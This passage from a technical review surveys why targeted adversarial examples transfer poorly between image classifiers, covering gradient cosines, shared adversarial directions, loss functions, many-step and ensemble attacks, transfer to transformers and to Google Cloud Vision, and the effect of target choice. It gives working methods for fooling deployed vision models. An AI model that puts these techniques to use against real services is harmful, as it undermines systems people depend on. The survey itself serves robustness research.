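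That is enough to move the image out of class k, but not necessarily into class l, because the same movement may raise a third label's score even more, as Charles and colleagues note after the theorem. Their guarantee therefore covers only untargeted transfer, even though they construct the direction with a particular label in mind. It also sets no limit on how far the image has to move, so it is about shared directions rather than small changes.

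The theorem does not extend to deep networks. Charles and colleagues prove related results for some two-layer networks, but only with two labels. An example that leaves one class must then enter the other, so targeted and untargeted transfer cannot differ.

### Nearly orthogonal gradients

Liu and colleagues also compared the networks' gradients and found them almost orthogonal (at right angles to each other). This seems to be a simple reason why transfer fails. A network's gradient is the direction that most changes its answer, so if two networks' gradients are orthogonal, a perturbation made for one should hardly affect the other.

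How much it should affect the second follows from a short calculation. Let g be the source model's gradient, and suppose the attacker moves the image a distance ε along it, so that the perturbation is δ = ε·g/‖g‖. For a small step, the victim's logit for label k changes by roughly the dot product of the perturbation with that logit's own gradient:

Δz_k ≈ δ · ∇z_k = ε · ‖∇z_k‖ · cos θ_k,

where θ_k is the angle between g and ∇z_k. The change is the budget (as a Euclidean length) times the size of the victim's gradient times the cosine of the angle. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derives the same formula for the victim's loss. A direct attack on the victim would have a cosine of 1, so the cosine gives the fraction of a direct attack's effect that survives the transfer.

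The average cosine over the photographs was 0.03 to 0.04 between pairs of ResNets, 0.02 between VGG-16 and each other network, and 0.01 between GoogLeNet and each ResNet. A cosine of 0.02 corresponds to an angle of 88.9 degrees and 2% of a direct attack's effect.

These values mean that the gradients are nearly at right angles but still weakly related. The cosine between two random directions in N dimensions is typically about 1/√N in size, which is 0.0026 for 150,528 colour values. The measured averages are 4 to 16 times that. Chance cosines are also negative as often as positive, so their average over many photographs should be close to zero, but all ten pairs of networks had a positive average.

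The strong form of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation predicts that different models have similar gradients. The cosines are evidence against it, since the gradients were only slightly similar on ImageNet.

Nearly orthogonal gradients cannot by themselves explain why target labels fail to transfer, because untargeted attacks transfer despite them. The clearest example is the one-step attack, which moves the image exactly along the source model's gradient. Other networks misclassified 82% of those images, even though the cosines between their gradients and the source model's were only a few hundredths.

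A large distortion can make up for a small cosine. At a distortion of 23 and a cosine of 0.02, the formula predicts the same effect on the victim as a direct attack with a distortion of 0.46. In the tests with very small changes, direct attacks with distortions of 1.2 to 1.6 fooled the source model every time, and Liu and colleagues weren't looking for the smallest distortion that would work, so 0.46 may well be enough for many photographs. However, the formula is only rough at this distance. It predicts that moving backwards along the gradient makes the correct label safer, which was wrong on the anemone fish map.

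Another problem with using these cosines to explain targeted failures is that the paper gives no separate cosines for targeted gradients. A targeted attack depends on how the victim's target logit moves relative to every other logit. Suppose the target logit had a cosine of 0.02 with the perturbation and every other wrong label had only a chance cosine. The largest of about a thousand chance values is typically about 3.2 times the usual size, or 0.008 here. If the gradients were of similar size, the target logit would then rise more than any other, and with a large enough perturbation budget the victim would usually predict the target label.

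In the experiment, the target label scored highest about 1.6% of the time, so something in this calculation must be wrong. The cosine for target labels may be much lower than 0.02. The perturbation may also raise the scores of some other labels far more than chance would, as the networks' frequent output of "jigsaw puzzle" suggests. Or the first-order formula may be inaccurate over such distances. The 2016 measurements are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

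Repeated attacks compute a new gradient at every step. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the cosine between source and victim gradients during an untargeted repeated attack. After the first few iterations, the two gradients tended to point in increasingly different directions. Cosines measured at the original photograph may therefore overstate how closely an attack's later steps align with the victim's gradient.

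*TRS* (2021), a paper on training ensembles to resist transfer, points out that two boundaries can lie arbitrarily close together even when their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. An example is two sawtooth lines running side by side, where one climbs at 45 degrees whenever the other descends at 45 degrees. The shortest way across one line is always at right angles to the shortest way across the other. But if the teeth are tiny, the lines stay within a tooth of each other, and any step much longer than a tooth crosses both. The paper's proof of low transfer therefore requires the models to be smooth, which rules out such teeth, as well as to have orthogonal gradients.

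Near-orthogonality may even make ensemble attacks easier. If four source models have orthogonal gradients of equal length, the sum of the gradients has a cosine of 1/2 with each. One step along that sum can then have half the effect of a direct attack on every network, because the part of the step that attacks one network barely interferes with the attack on the others. By this calculation, the ensemble's gradient is almost orthogonal to a member's only if that member's gradient is much shorter than the rest, whereas Liu and colleagues suggested it would be almost orthogonal to every member's.

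### How many directions do two models share?

A gradient is only one direction, and a victim model could share many other adversarial directions with the source model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tried to count these shared directions, mostly on MNIST and only for untargeted attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues relied on a limit to how many orthogonal directions can all point partly along the gradient. At most 1/α² of them can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, because the squares of their cosines cannot add up to more than 1. The proof also gives a way to construct that many. They built such sets for various values of α and counted how many of the directions fooled the source model, and how many of those also fooled a victim model.

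For two fully connected networks and an L2 budget of 5 on a 0–1 scale, an average of 44 orthogonal directions per digit fooled the source model, and about 25 of these also fooled the victim. A random perturbation of the same length, drawn from the space the directions span, fooled the source 99% of the time and the victim 89%. For two convolutional networks, a type better suited to images, only 15 directions fooled the source and 2 of them also fooled the victim, though random perturbations drawn the same way still fooled the victim 63% of the time.

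The distortion budget was large. On an image with 784 pixels, an L2 distance of 5 is a root-mean-square deviation of about 46 grey levels, twice that in the main ImageNet tests of 2016.

Paiton and colleagues found a flaw that makes the count of 25 shared dimensions unreliable. Before testing a perturbed digit, Tramèr and colleagues clipped any pixel outside the 0–1 range, which changes the perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the construction on 100 MNIST digits, no pair of directions was still exactly orthogonal after clipping.

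The broader claim, that adversarial images fill large connected regions, has held up better. Paiton and colleagues used a method that stays within the pixel limits from the start. It finds the direction in which the boundary is closest, then the closest direction at right angles to that one, and so on. They tested 100 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures with ten labels, and found 50 such directions for each image. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next. They did not test whether the directions transferred.

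The wrong labels across these decision boundaries were unevenly distributed. For ordinary networks and pictures of cars, they were about as concentrated as an even split between two or three labels. An untargeted attack that crosses the nearest boundary will therefore tend to end in one of a few classes, and an attacker who wants a different class has to move the image further or in another direction.

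### How far apart are the boundaries?

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. They moved from a test image along a straight line and recorded how far they went before each of two models changed its label. They took the difference between the two distances as the gap between the boundaries. Each line ran towards an adversarial image, the nearest test image of another class, or a random point with another label.

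For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the boundary along all three kinds of line. With two neural networks on MNIST, the source's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the average gap between the source's and victim's boundaries was 0.32. A perturbation of length 5 goes well past both. The main exception was adversarial directions computed on a support vector machine, where the gaps were much larger.

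These measurements support what the anemone fish maps suggested. They cover many more images and quantify the gap between the models' boundaries, though on much easier tasks. They explain why a perturbation that takes an image out of its class on one model usually does so on another. But the test places a boundary wherever a model stops giving the true label, regardless of which label replaces it. Two models could have a gap of zero and still give different wrong labels beyond the boundary, and the measurements would not show the difference.

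Tramèr and colleagues came close to testing a target label in one experiment. They averaged the training images of each digit, then perturbed an image of one digit along the difference between its class average and that of another chosen digit. This method needs no source model. With a maximum change of 0.3 per pixel, accuracy fell to between 2% for a linear model and 66% for a convolutional network. They reported only accuracy, so it is unknown how often the models predicted the chosen digit.

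### A dataset on which transfer fails

Transfer was so common by 2017 that it might have been unavoidable between any two accurate models that adversarial images can fool. Tramèr and colleagues built a counterexample. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel values, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and adversarial images transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

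They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Their product now identified the digit perfectly, but no weighted sum of them could. The quadratic model learned to rely on the product, while the linear model had to keep using the shape of the digit.

Each model was still easy to fool. The usual small changes to the digit fooled the linear model, and changing the signs in the two centre pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither kind of change fooled the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

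Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset behaves this way. The example has only two labels, so it concerns untargeted transfer, but the mechanism could also apply to targeted transfer. If two ImageNet networks recognise "jacamar" by partly different patterns, an attack on one need not add the patterns that the other uses, while an ensemble attack has to add both.

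## How much of the failure was weak optimisation, 2018 to 2026

For several years after the 2016 experiment, most researchers assumed that targeted images made on a single ordinary network would almost never work on others. Dong and colleagues' momentum attack made untargeted transfer much more reliable, but when Inkawhich and colleagues tested it, victim models still gave the target label less than 3% of the time. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) described targeted transfer as a problem that Dong and colleagues had left for future research. Some groups trained extra networks for each target label instead of relying on the classifier's gradients alone.

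The 2016 ensemble results gave reason to doubt this pessimism. The ensemble attack had found images that several networks classified as the target, and the single-source attack had missed them. A better search on one network might find such images too.

### A loss that fades as the attack succeeds

Li and colleagues blamed the loss function. The standard targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the target label, which in terms of logits is

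L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Differentiating with respect to the logits gives

∂L/∂z_t = p_t − 1, and ∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ for every other label j.

At the start of an attack, p_t is close to 0, so the gradient on the target logit is close to −1. As the source model becomes confident in the target, p_t approaches 1 and this gradient approaches zero. The gradients on the other logits also approach zero, because the other probabilities add up to 1 − p_t. The target logit's gradient is about −0.04 when it leads each of the 999 others by 10, and about −0.000002 when it leads them by 20.

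A simpler loss, −z_t, avoids this. Its gradient with respect to the target logit is −1 however confident the source model is, so the attack keeps raising the target's score.

A small gradient doesn't by itself stop the usual attack, which moves each pixel value by a fixed step and uses only the gradient's sign. The momentum method of Dong and colleagues also ignores the gradient's size, because it rescales every gradient to the same total magnitude before adding it to a running sum. Li and colleagues thought this rescaling was part of the problem, because late in the attack the gradient carries little information but still gets full weight, and the accumulated direction hardly changes from one step to the next. They tracked attacks on ten photographs over 20 steps and found that successive perturbations were nearly parallel by the end. Targeted attacks need to be able to change direction,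 though a steady direction suits untargeted ones.

Li and colleagues also objected that the standard loss has no separate term for moving the image away from its original class, so the victim model may still recognise the original object. They replaced cross-entropy with a distance from hyperbolic geometry, whose gradient grows as the image approaches the target, and added a term that pushes the image away from the true label. They reported an average improvement of 8% over earlier attacks, but they tested the new loss only on images made with several source models at once.

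### Three hundred steps instead of twenty

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that a simpler loss and more optimisation steps removed much of the difficulty. Earlier papers on targeted transfer had typically stopped after 20 steps or fewer, as was normal for untargeted attacks, which succeed quickly. Zhao and colleagues ran up to 300 steps on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, using the target labels supplied with the dataset and changing no pixel value by more than 16/255. A run of 100 steps took about one second per image, so computing time was not a good reason to stop at 20.

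All their main attacks combined three techniques from untargeted research: momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing. Gradient smoothing blurs the gradient with a small filter, which approximates averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the image. Random resizing scales the image to a random size and pads the edges before it enters the source model, and the size and position change at each step.

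When Zhao and colleagues added the techniques one at a time, random resizing raised the targeted rate substantially, while momentum or smoothing alone made little difference. If the source model classifies a pattern as the target only at one exact size and position, the pattern stops working when the next step resizes the image, so over many steps the attack accumulates changes that work on the source model across many versions of the image. Smoothing adds less variety because it uses the same filter every time. Momentum helps the attack avoid poor solutions, but they argue that it does little to make the direction towards a particular label more accurate.

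The following table lists the targeted transfer rates for some of their pairs, in percent. All three techniques were active in every column.

| Source → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | −z_t, 20 steps | −z_t, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
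| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 43.7 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 13.2 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 11.2 |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 5.3 |

The new loss and the extra steps helped much more together than separately. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, changing only the loss added 2.4 percentage points and increasing only the number of steps added 15.7, but doing both added 45.6. Comparing the losses at only 20 steps would have made the new one look like a minor improvement.

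Both losses made the source model give the target label essentially every time, so success on the source model could not have revealed the difference either. The victim model, however, gave the target label a much higher probability and rank on the images made with −z_t. An attack can therefore succeed almost every time on its source model and still have a lot of room to improve on other models.

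More steps alone would probably not have changed the 2016 result, because the cross-entropy loss that Liu and colleagues used had already stopped falling after 100 iterations. Their attack also had no random resizing. The later attack succeeded far more often with smaller changes to the image, which confirms that the 2016 attack did not fail because the allowed changes were too small.

The loss −z_t, which has no separate term pushing away from the true label, did better than the loss of Li and colleagues on nearly every pair of models. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, their loss reached 14.7% after 300 steps, lower than plain cross-entropy. These results do not support treating such a term as essential.

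### What the better loss changes

If a sign-based attack ignores the size of the gradient, it isn't obvious why replacing a vanishing gradient should help so much. Part of the answer is that the two losses point in different directions. With respect to the image, the cross-entropy gradient is

∇L = −(1 − p_t) · ( ∇z_t − Σ qⱼ ∇zⱼ ), with qⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − p_t),

where the sum covers every label except the target. The factor (1 − p_t) is the part that vanishes, and taking the sign removes it. What remains is a direction that raises the target logit and lowers a weighted average of the others. Nearly all the weight goes to the labels that score highest on the source model.

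Those labels may not be the ones that compete with the target on the victim model. In the earlier example with a cat, a dog and a frog, the attack kept the frog score down on the source model, but frog still scored highest on the victim. Minimising −z_t uses the entire perturbation to raise the target's score. Zhao and colleagues also tried the Carlini and Wagner loss, which increases the target's lead over the highest-scoring other label. The gradient of this loss does not shrink gradually as the lead grows, but with ResNet-50 as the source, the loss did 20% worse on average than −z_t. Zhao and colleagues suggest that holding down the other labels uses up some of the capacity to raise the target.

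In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked the logits of 50 adversarial images as they were optimised on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy loss, the target's lead over the strongest other labels grew quickly and then levelled off, after which all the top logits fell together. With −z_t as the loss, the lead kept growing, although the other logits rose as well.

Dividing all the logits by a constant T before applying softmax tested whether the plateau limited transfer. This makes the source model's predictions look less confident than they are. An attack that normally stalls at a lead of 10 should stall at around 50 with T = 5. The gradient on the target logit becomes (p̂_t − 1)/T, where p̂_t is the softened probability, and it stays useful for much longer.

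The targeted success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 after 300 steps was 42.7% at T = 1, which is ordinary cross-entropy. It fell to 19.5% at T = 0.5 and rose to 77.8% at T = 5. At T = 100 it was 72.3%, almost the same as the 71.8% that Weng and colleagues measured for −z_t. They show that when T is very large, all 1,000 softened probabilities are nearly equal, so the pushes on the other labels nearly cancel and the gradient points in the same direction as that of −z_t. The gradient is about T times smaller, but this doesn't change the update because the step uses only the gradient's sign.

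Changing a single constant raised the rate from 20% to 78% on the same two networks, which is strong evidence that the standard loss limited transfer. Ignoring the competing labels entirely is not always best, since T = 5 did slightly better than −z_t. With VGG-16 as the source, however, −z_t did better, reaching 11.6% on ResNet-50 compared with 6.9% for T = 5.

### Overfitting to one model and one photograph

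Kurakin and colleagues guessed in 2016 that repeated steps overfit the image to the source model. Random resizing probably helps because it makes this overfitting harder. Wei, Chen and colleagues found indirect evidence for this explanation in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022). They made targeted perturbations on DenseNet-121, some with a plain repeated attack and others with the three techniques that Zhao and colleagues used. They then added each perturbation to all the other photographs and counted how many of the resulting images DenseNet-121 classified as the target.

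For every photograph, the perturbation made with the three techniques worked on more of the other photographs than the plain perturbation did. It also made the network's internal responses to different photographs more alike. Compared with a plain perturbation, it seems to depend less on details of the image it was made for and to contain more evidence for the target on its own.

Wei and colleagues infer that perturbations which work on many photographs also tend to work on many models. They tested the perturbations only on the source model, so they measured how well these carry over to other photographs, not to other models. Their evidence for the link is that the attack that transferred better between models also produced perturbations that worked on more photographs, but random resizing could have caused both.

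Their attack uses this idea and also optimises the same perturbation on a random crop of the photograph, enlarged to full size. Later comparisons disagree about how much this adds. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 42.2% from ResNet-50 to four victims, compared with 38.6% for −z_t. In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the attack always succeeded on ResNet-50 but reached only 6.2% on VGG-16, where −z_t reached 22.8%. Small differences in set-up seem to decide whether a method of this kind helps, so an improvement of a few points in one paper is weak evidence about transfer in general.

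### Some pairs stayed difficult

Zhao and colleagues showed that single-source targeted transfer, previously believed to be nearly impossible, can succeed, but only for some pairs of models. With VGG-16 as the source, no victim gave the target label more than 13.2% of the time, and with Inception-v3 as the source the maximum was 5.3%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet and DenseNet are better sources because they have skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers. They suspect that Inception-v3 is hard to attack because its design is unusually complicated.

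The rates also depend heavily on direction. The rate was 62.7% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 but only 11.2% from VGG-16 to ResNet-50. For most of the photographs, the attack on ResNet-50 found an image that both networks give the target label. The same image would count as a success for the attack on VGG-16, so the lower rate comes from that attack failing to find such images, not from a lack of them.

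Weng and colleagues later found many more transferable targeted examples with a stronger attack, which pastes the altered image onto a 3D object, such as a book or a pillow, and renders it from a random angle before computing the gradient. This works like random resizing but with a much wider range of changes. The success rate from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 was 71.1% with −z_t as the loss and 79.5% with T = 5. Zhao and colleagues had measured 13.2% for that pair, and 0.1% with cross-entropy. The rate from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 rose from 9.4% to 67.4%.

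VGG-16's poor results as a source were therefore also mostly due to weak optimisation. Inception-v3 remained a weak source even with the 3D method, with a transfer rate of no more than 35% on any of the seven ordinary victims. The cause may be what Inception-v3 has learned or an architecture whose gradients are hard to use, and these transfer rates alone are not enough to tell which.

### Several source models, and a commercial service

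Optimisation also matters for ensembles. Zhao and colleagues repeated the ensemble attack with three ResNets and three Inception-family networks, using five as sources and the sixth as the victim. After 100 steps, the victim gave the target label to an average of 88.1% of the images with −z_t, 87.7% with cross-entropy and 84.4% with the loss of Li and colleagues. After 20 steps, the loss of Li and colleagues had reached 56.8% and cross-entropy 51.6%, so stopping early would have reversed their ranking.

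The choice of loss made little difference here, probably because every victim model had a similar architecture to some of the source models. To avoid this overlap, Zhao and colleagues used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, crafting examples on three and testing them on the fourth. Both −z_t and cross-entropy had much higher success rates than with a single source, but −z_t did much better than the other losses. Inception-v3 was again the hardest victim.

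Targeted examples made on an ensemble from one family can also transfer very well to some other families. In a separate test with ten target labels, DenseNet-121 gave the target label to 99.4% of the images made by attacking four ResNets at once, and VGG-16 to 97.7%. The rates were 75.9% and 72.5% when ResNet-50 was the only source. In 2016, an ensemble of three ResNets and GoogLeNet had reached 24% on VGG-16. The older and newer tests differ in several ways, but the newer result makes it hard to believe that VGG-16 shares little of the ResNets' target regions.

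Zhao and colleagues also tested images from all four architectures on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service. They counted a targeted success if the service returned the target or a label with a similar meaning, and an untargeted success if it did not return the correct label. Replacing cross-entropy with −z_t raised the targeted success rate on 100 images from 7% to 18%, but the untargeted rate stayed at 51%. Weng and colleagues later measured 16% and 51% for −z_t. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues reached a targeted rate of 47% with one slightly robust model as the source.

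### Transfer to transformers

Until about 2021, nearly all these experiments used convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image. Many newer classifiers are transformers, which divide the image into patches and calculate how the patches relate to each other. Transformers are a harder test of targeted transfer from a convolutional network because the two designs have less in common.

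Zeng and colleagues suggest that networks often rely on different parts of an image to identify the target class. They used a standard method to highlight the parts that contribute most to a label. In one example, an attack on VGG-16 altered an image so that it would be labelled "marmoset" (a small monkey). VGG-16 relied on one region of the altered image, the three victim networks relied on different ones, and none of the three gave the target label.

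The attack divides the image into 16 blocks. At each step, it pushes the whole image towards the target class, along with nine of the blocks, each shown alone on a plain background. The image should then contain evidence for the target in many places. With ResNet-50 as the source model, this raised the targeted success rate on Swin, a transformer, from 13.4% with the target-logit loss −z_t alone to 28.8%. On ViT, another transformer, the rate rose from 2.7% to 9.2%. On DenseNet-121, where transfer already worked well, the relative improvement was smaller, from 70.0% to 78.5%.

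Zeng and colleagues also measured how much of each victim's highlighted area overlapped with the source's. With VGG-16 as the source and a cross-entropy attack, the average overlap rose from 25–38% to 50–65%. This fits their explanation, but the attack is also meant to enlarge the source's highlighted area, which would by itself increase the overlap. The higher transfer rates are better evidence that the location of the target pattern matters.

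The February 2026 benchmark has the broadest comparison of recent attacks. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the only source model, ran 300 steps and again allowed a maximum change of 16/255. The table shows the percentage targeted success rates of three attacks. The last four victim models are transformers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
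|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −z_t | 57.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 24.7 | 10.5 |
| Everywhere attack | 99.8 | 64.2 | 44.5 | 23.0 | 46.0 | 72.6 | 54.7 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 41.5 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 84.3 |

L2T had the highest rate on every victim in the table, clearly above the everywhere attack, which the accompanying text credits with the best results. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step, and its designers intended it for untargeted attacks. Like random resizing in 2020, it forces the perturbation to work on many versions of the image.

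Targeted success rates also differ widely between transformers. ViT gave the target label to fewer than half as many of the L2T images as Visformer did. Visformer has convolutional layers in its early stages, which may help adversarial examples made on a ResNet transfer to it. Zeng and colleagues found the same order among ViT, PiT and Visformer with their own attack but did not explain it.

The row for −z_t needs caution because the attack failed on its own source model for 43% of the images. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it almost always succeeded on the source and reached 62.7% on VGG-16. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and which they note are more robust. If the benchmark used these weights, that could explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, rates from different papers can differ by a factor of three for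 nominally the same pair of architectures.

Using several convolutional networks as source models does not guarantee transfer to transformers. With a plain ensemble attack, three of the four convolutional networks in the benchmark gave the target label to at least 98.9% of the images, but no transformer gave it to more than 0.9%. The L2T images were made with only one network and did far better on the transformers, so the variety of transformations mattered more here than the number of source models.

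### How much of the gap remains?

For some pairs, the targeted rate is now close to the untargeted one. In the benchmark's untargeted tests, Swin misclassified 86.4% of L2T images, compared with a targeted rate of 84.3%. On ViT, the untargeted rate was 63.2% and the targeted rate was 41.5%. On Visformer, the targeted rate was higher, at 93.6% against 88.0%. This is possible because the untargeted attack ran for only 10 steps and the targeted one for 300. An untargeted attack with 300 steps might widen the gap again, but the current gap is much smaller than the one in 2016, when the rates were 80% and 1.6%.

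*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) reports far less favourable results. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that an untargeted test with a maximum change of 16/255 can exaggerate transfer, because a large enough change may damage the image for any model. They therefore ran the same attacks with a target label and with a maximum change of 4/255. They used 500 photographs that every model classified correctly, with ResNet-50 as the source. The victims were ViT-B, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network. The table shows the average rates over these victims, in percent.

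| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated steps | 6.2 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 1.6 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 11.7 | 14.3 | 0.3 |

MEF searches for images on which the attack still works after small further changes, and OPS combines many random transformations and small perturbations. OPS had the highest average under all four conditions. Reducing the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 4/255 lowered both kinds of transfer, but it nearly eliminated targeted transfer. The untargeted rate for OPS was about six times its targeted rate at 16/255 and almost 50 times as high at 4/255.

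The plain attack's untargeted rate of 6.2% suggests that a change of 16/255 does not by itself cause many errors. The perturbations from MEF and OPS must have had some more specific property that made the victim models misclassify images, though rarely as the target label.

These tests used only 10 steps, a practice Zhao and colleagues had criticised. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower rates mainly to weaker transfer rather than failed optimisation, because the attacks often still succeeded on the source model. At 16/255, that holds for OPS, which always succeeded on ResNet-50, but MEF produced the target label there for only 61.8% of the images. Another attack did so for only 13.6%, so its failure on the victim models is weak evidence about transfer.

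With 300 steps in the February benchmark, OPS reached 24.8% on Swin and 13.0% on ViT, compared with 4.4% and 10.6% in the July study. The extra steps could explain the improvement, but the versions of the victim models may also differ. The July comparison did not include L2T, which did much better than OPS in the benchmark's targeted tests. The July rates at 16/255 are therefore well below what single-source attacks can achieve. At 4/255, the near-zero rates could come from the small budget, the short optimisation or both.

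## Which target is asked for, and out of how many labels

Better attacks have closed much of the gap for some pairs of networks, but the rates in those tests are averages over many target labels, and some labels are much easier to reach than others. The number of labels may also matter. *Targeted-Adversarial-Attack*, the winning code in a 2017 competition on targeted attacks, reports that neither its own images nor those of other entrants transferred well. It suggests that ImageNet's 1,000 labels may be the cause, because the boundary between two classes may differ from one model to another.

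Transfer might become harder as the attacker demands a more specific result. This is hard to test because experiments with more labels usually differ in other ways too. Carlini and Wagner got a target label to transfer almost every time between two MNIST networks with ten labels, but those networks were very similar. Liu and colleagues used networks with 1,000 labels and several different designs, and they picked targets that were far from the true label in meaning. Any of these differences could have lowered their transfer rate.

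### Near and distant targets

Zhao and colleagues varied only the target. They ranked all 1,000 labels by their scores on the original photograph, then always aimed for the label at a given position. In their example, the photograph shows a tabby cat, the next labels are "tiger cat" and "Egyptian cat", and "airplane" comes last.

Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with a different kind of attack in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*. The attack changes an image until the statistics of the source model's internal responses are similar to those for a real photograph of the target class. They made the images on DenseNet-121 in 20 steps, with a maximum change of about 18 grey levels, and tested them on ResNet-50. The table shows the targeted transfer rates from both studies in percent, with those from Zhao and colleagues in the first two rows.

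| Rank of the target label | 2 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9 | 76.7 | – | 49.7 | 43.1 | 37.0 | 25.1 |
| −z_t | 83.8 | 81.3 | – | 75.0 | 71.0 | 65.1 | 52.8 |
| Feature statistics | 38.0 | 21.1 | 11.2 | – | 5.1 | – | 1.7 |

Cross-entropy did slightly better than −z_t when the target was the second-ranked label, but less than half as well when it was the last. Weak optimisation therefore caused some of the difficulty of low-ranked targets. But even with −z_t, the success rate fell by 31 percentage points from the second-ranked label to the last.

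Zhao and colleagues do not name the two models in this test. The rates at rank 500 are close to the 42.6% and 72.5% that they measured for transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with the dataset's own targets, so they probably used that pair. If so, the dataset's targets are about as difficult as a label from the middle of the ranking.

In the test by Gao and colleagues, attacks aimed at the last-ranked label transferred about 22 times less often than those aimed at the second-ranked one. The drop was nearly as large among images that got the target label from DenseNet-121, the source model. The share of these that also got it from ResNet-50 fell from 44.9% to 2.2%.

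Gao and colleagues also compared second-ranked targets with random ones on all twelve pairings of four networks. The second-ranked targets transferred 5 to 56 times as often. Their lowest rate, 15.6% from VGG-19 to Inception-v3, was about twice the highest rate for random targets, 7.4% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, so the choice of target mattered more than the choice of networks. Gao and colleagues tuned the attacked layer separately for the two kinds of target, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

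Before the attack, the correct label leads the target on the victim model by D = z_y − z_t, and this lead is larger for more distant targets. The victim predicts the target only if the perturbation raises z_t − z_y by more than D. If a tenth of the attack's effect on the source model carries over to the victim, a target with D = 2 needs a gain of more than 20 on the source, and one with D = 15 needs more than 150. This may be why the loss −z_t helps most with distant targets, since it keeps raising the target's score after cross-entropy has stalled.

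*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) presents a related argument as a theorem that gives a lower bound on the chance of targeted transfer. The bound depends on the target's lead over the strongest competing label on an imagined classifier that makes no errors. But the paper assumes that making the image's content more related to the target never reduces this lead, so the theorem does not explain why related targets are easier.

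Attacks on near targets also benefit from errors unrelated to the attacker's choice of target. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined 289,244 adversarial images that had fooled a model other than their source. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was among the victim model's top five for the original photograph. One of those five was the correct label, so most of the errors fell on just four of the 999 wrong labels possible for each image. The second- and third-ranked labels alone accounted for 60%.

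An attack that only suppresses the correct label will therefore often produce the second-ranked label by accident. The 80% to 90% rates at rank 2 are better read as a measure of untargeted transfer than as evidence that an attacker can choose the label. Many of these errors are also minor. When the original photograph showed a dog or another canine, 85% of the wrong labels were other canines, which account for 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

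### What this means for the 2016 result

Labels far in meaning from the correct one usually rank low, but the ranking doesn't follow meaning exactly because it depends on how a model scores one particular photograph. The 2016 test probably belongs near the difficult end of the table because it used pairs such as broom and jacamar.

The later tests suggest roughly how much this lowered the rate. Between rank 500 and rank 1,000, success fell by a factor of 1.7 with cross-entropy and by a factor of 3 in the test by Gao and colleagues. If the 2016 attack behaved similarly, ordinary targets would have raised its success rate from 1.6% to about 3% to 5%. Inkawhich and colleagues used random targets in 2020, with smaller changes to the image, and still found rates of only 0.3% to 2.9%. The distant targets probably lowered the 2016 rate, but they were not the main reason it was low.

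The difficulty of a target also depends on the starting photograph. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) describes attacks in which the source model lacks the target label, so the attacker aims for a related one. When the attack aimed for "lizard" to make six victim models output "snake", it succeeded on 84% of monkey photographs but only 32% of clothing photographs. For "beetle", the rates ranged from 51% for terriers to 16% for fungi. The best starting class varied by target, so no single ranking of starting classes predicts which attacks will work.

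### The odds for a single image

Averages over many photographs hide these differences. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, instead estimated the chance that one particular image would transfer to a newly trained network. They trained a source model and 100 victim models on MNIST, all with the same design and training data, so that only the random starting weights differed. From each of 1,000 digits they made 100 adversarial images. The estimate for an image x′ is the share of victims that it fools:

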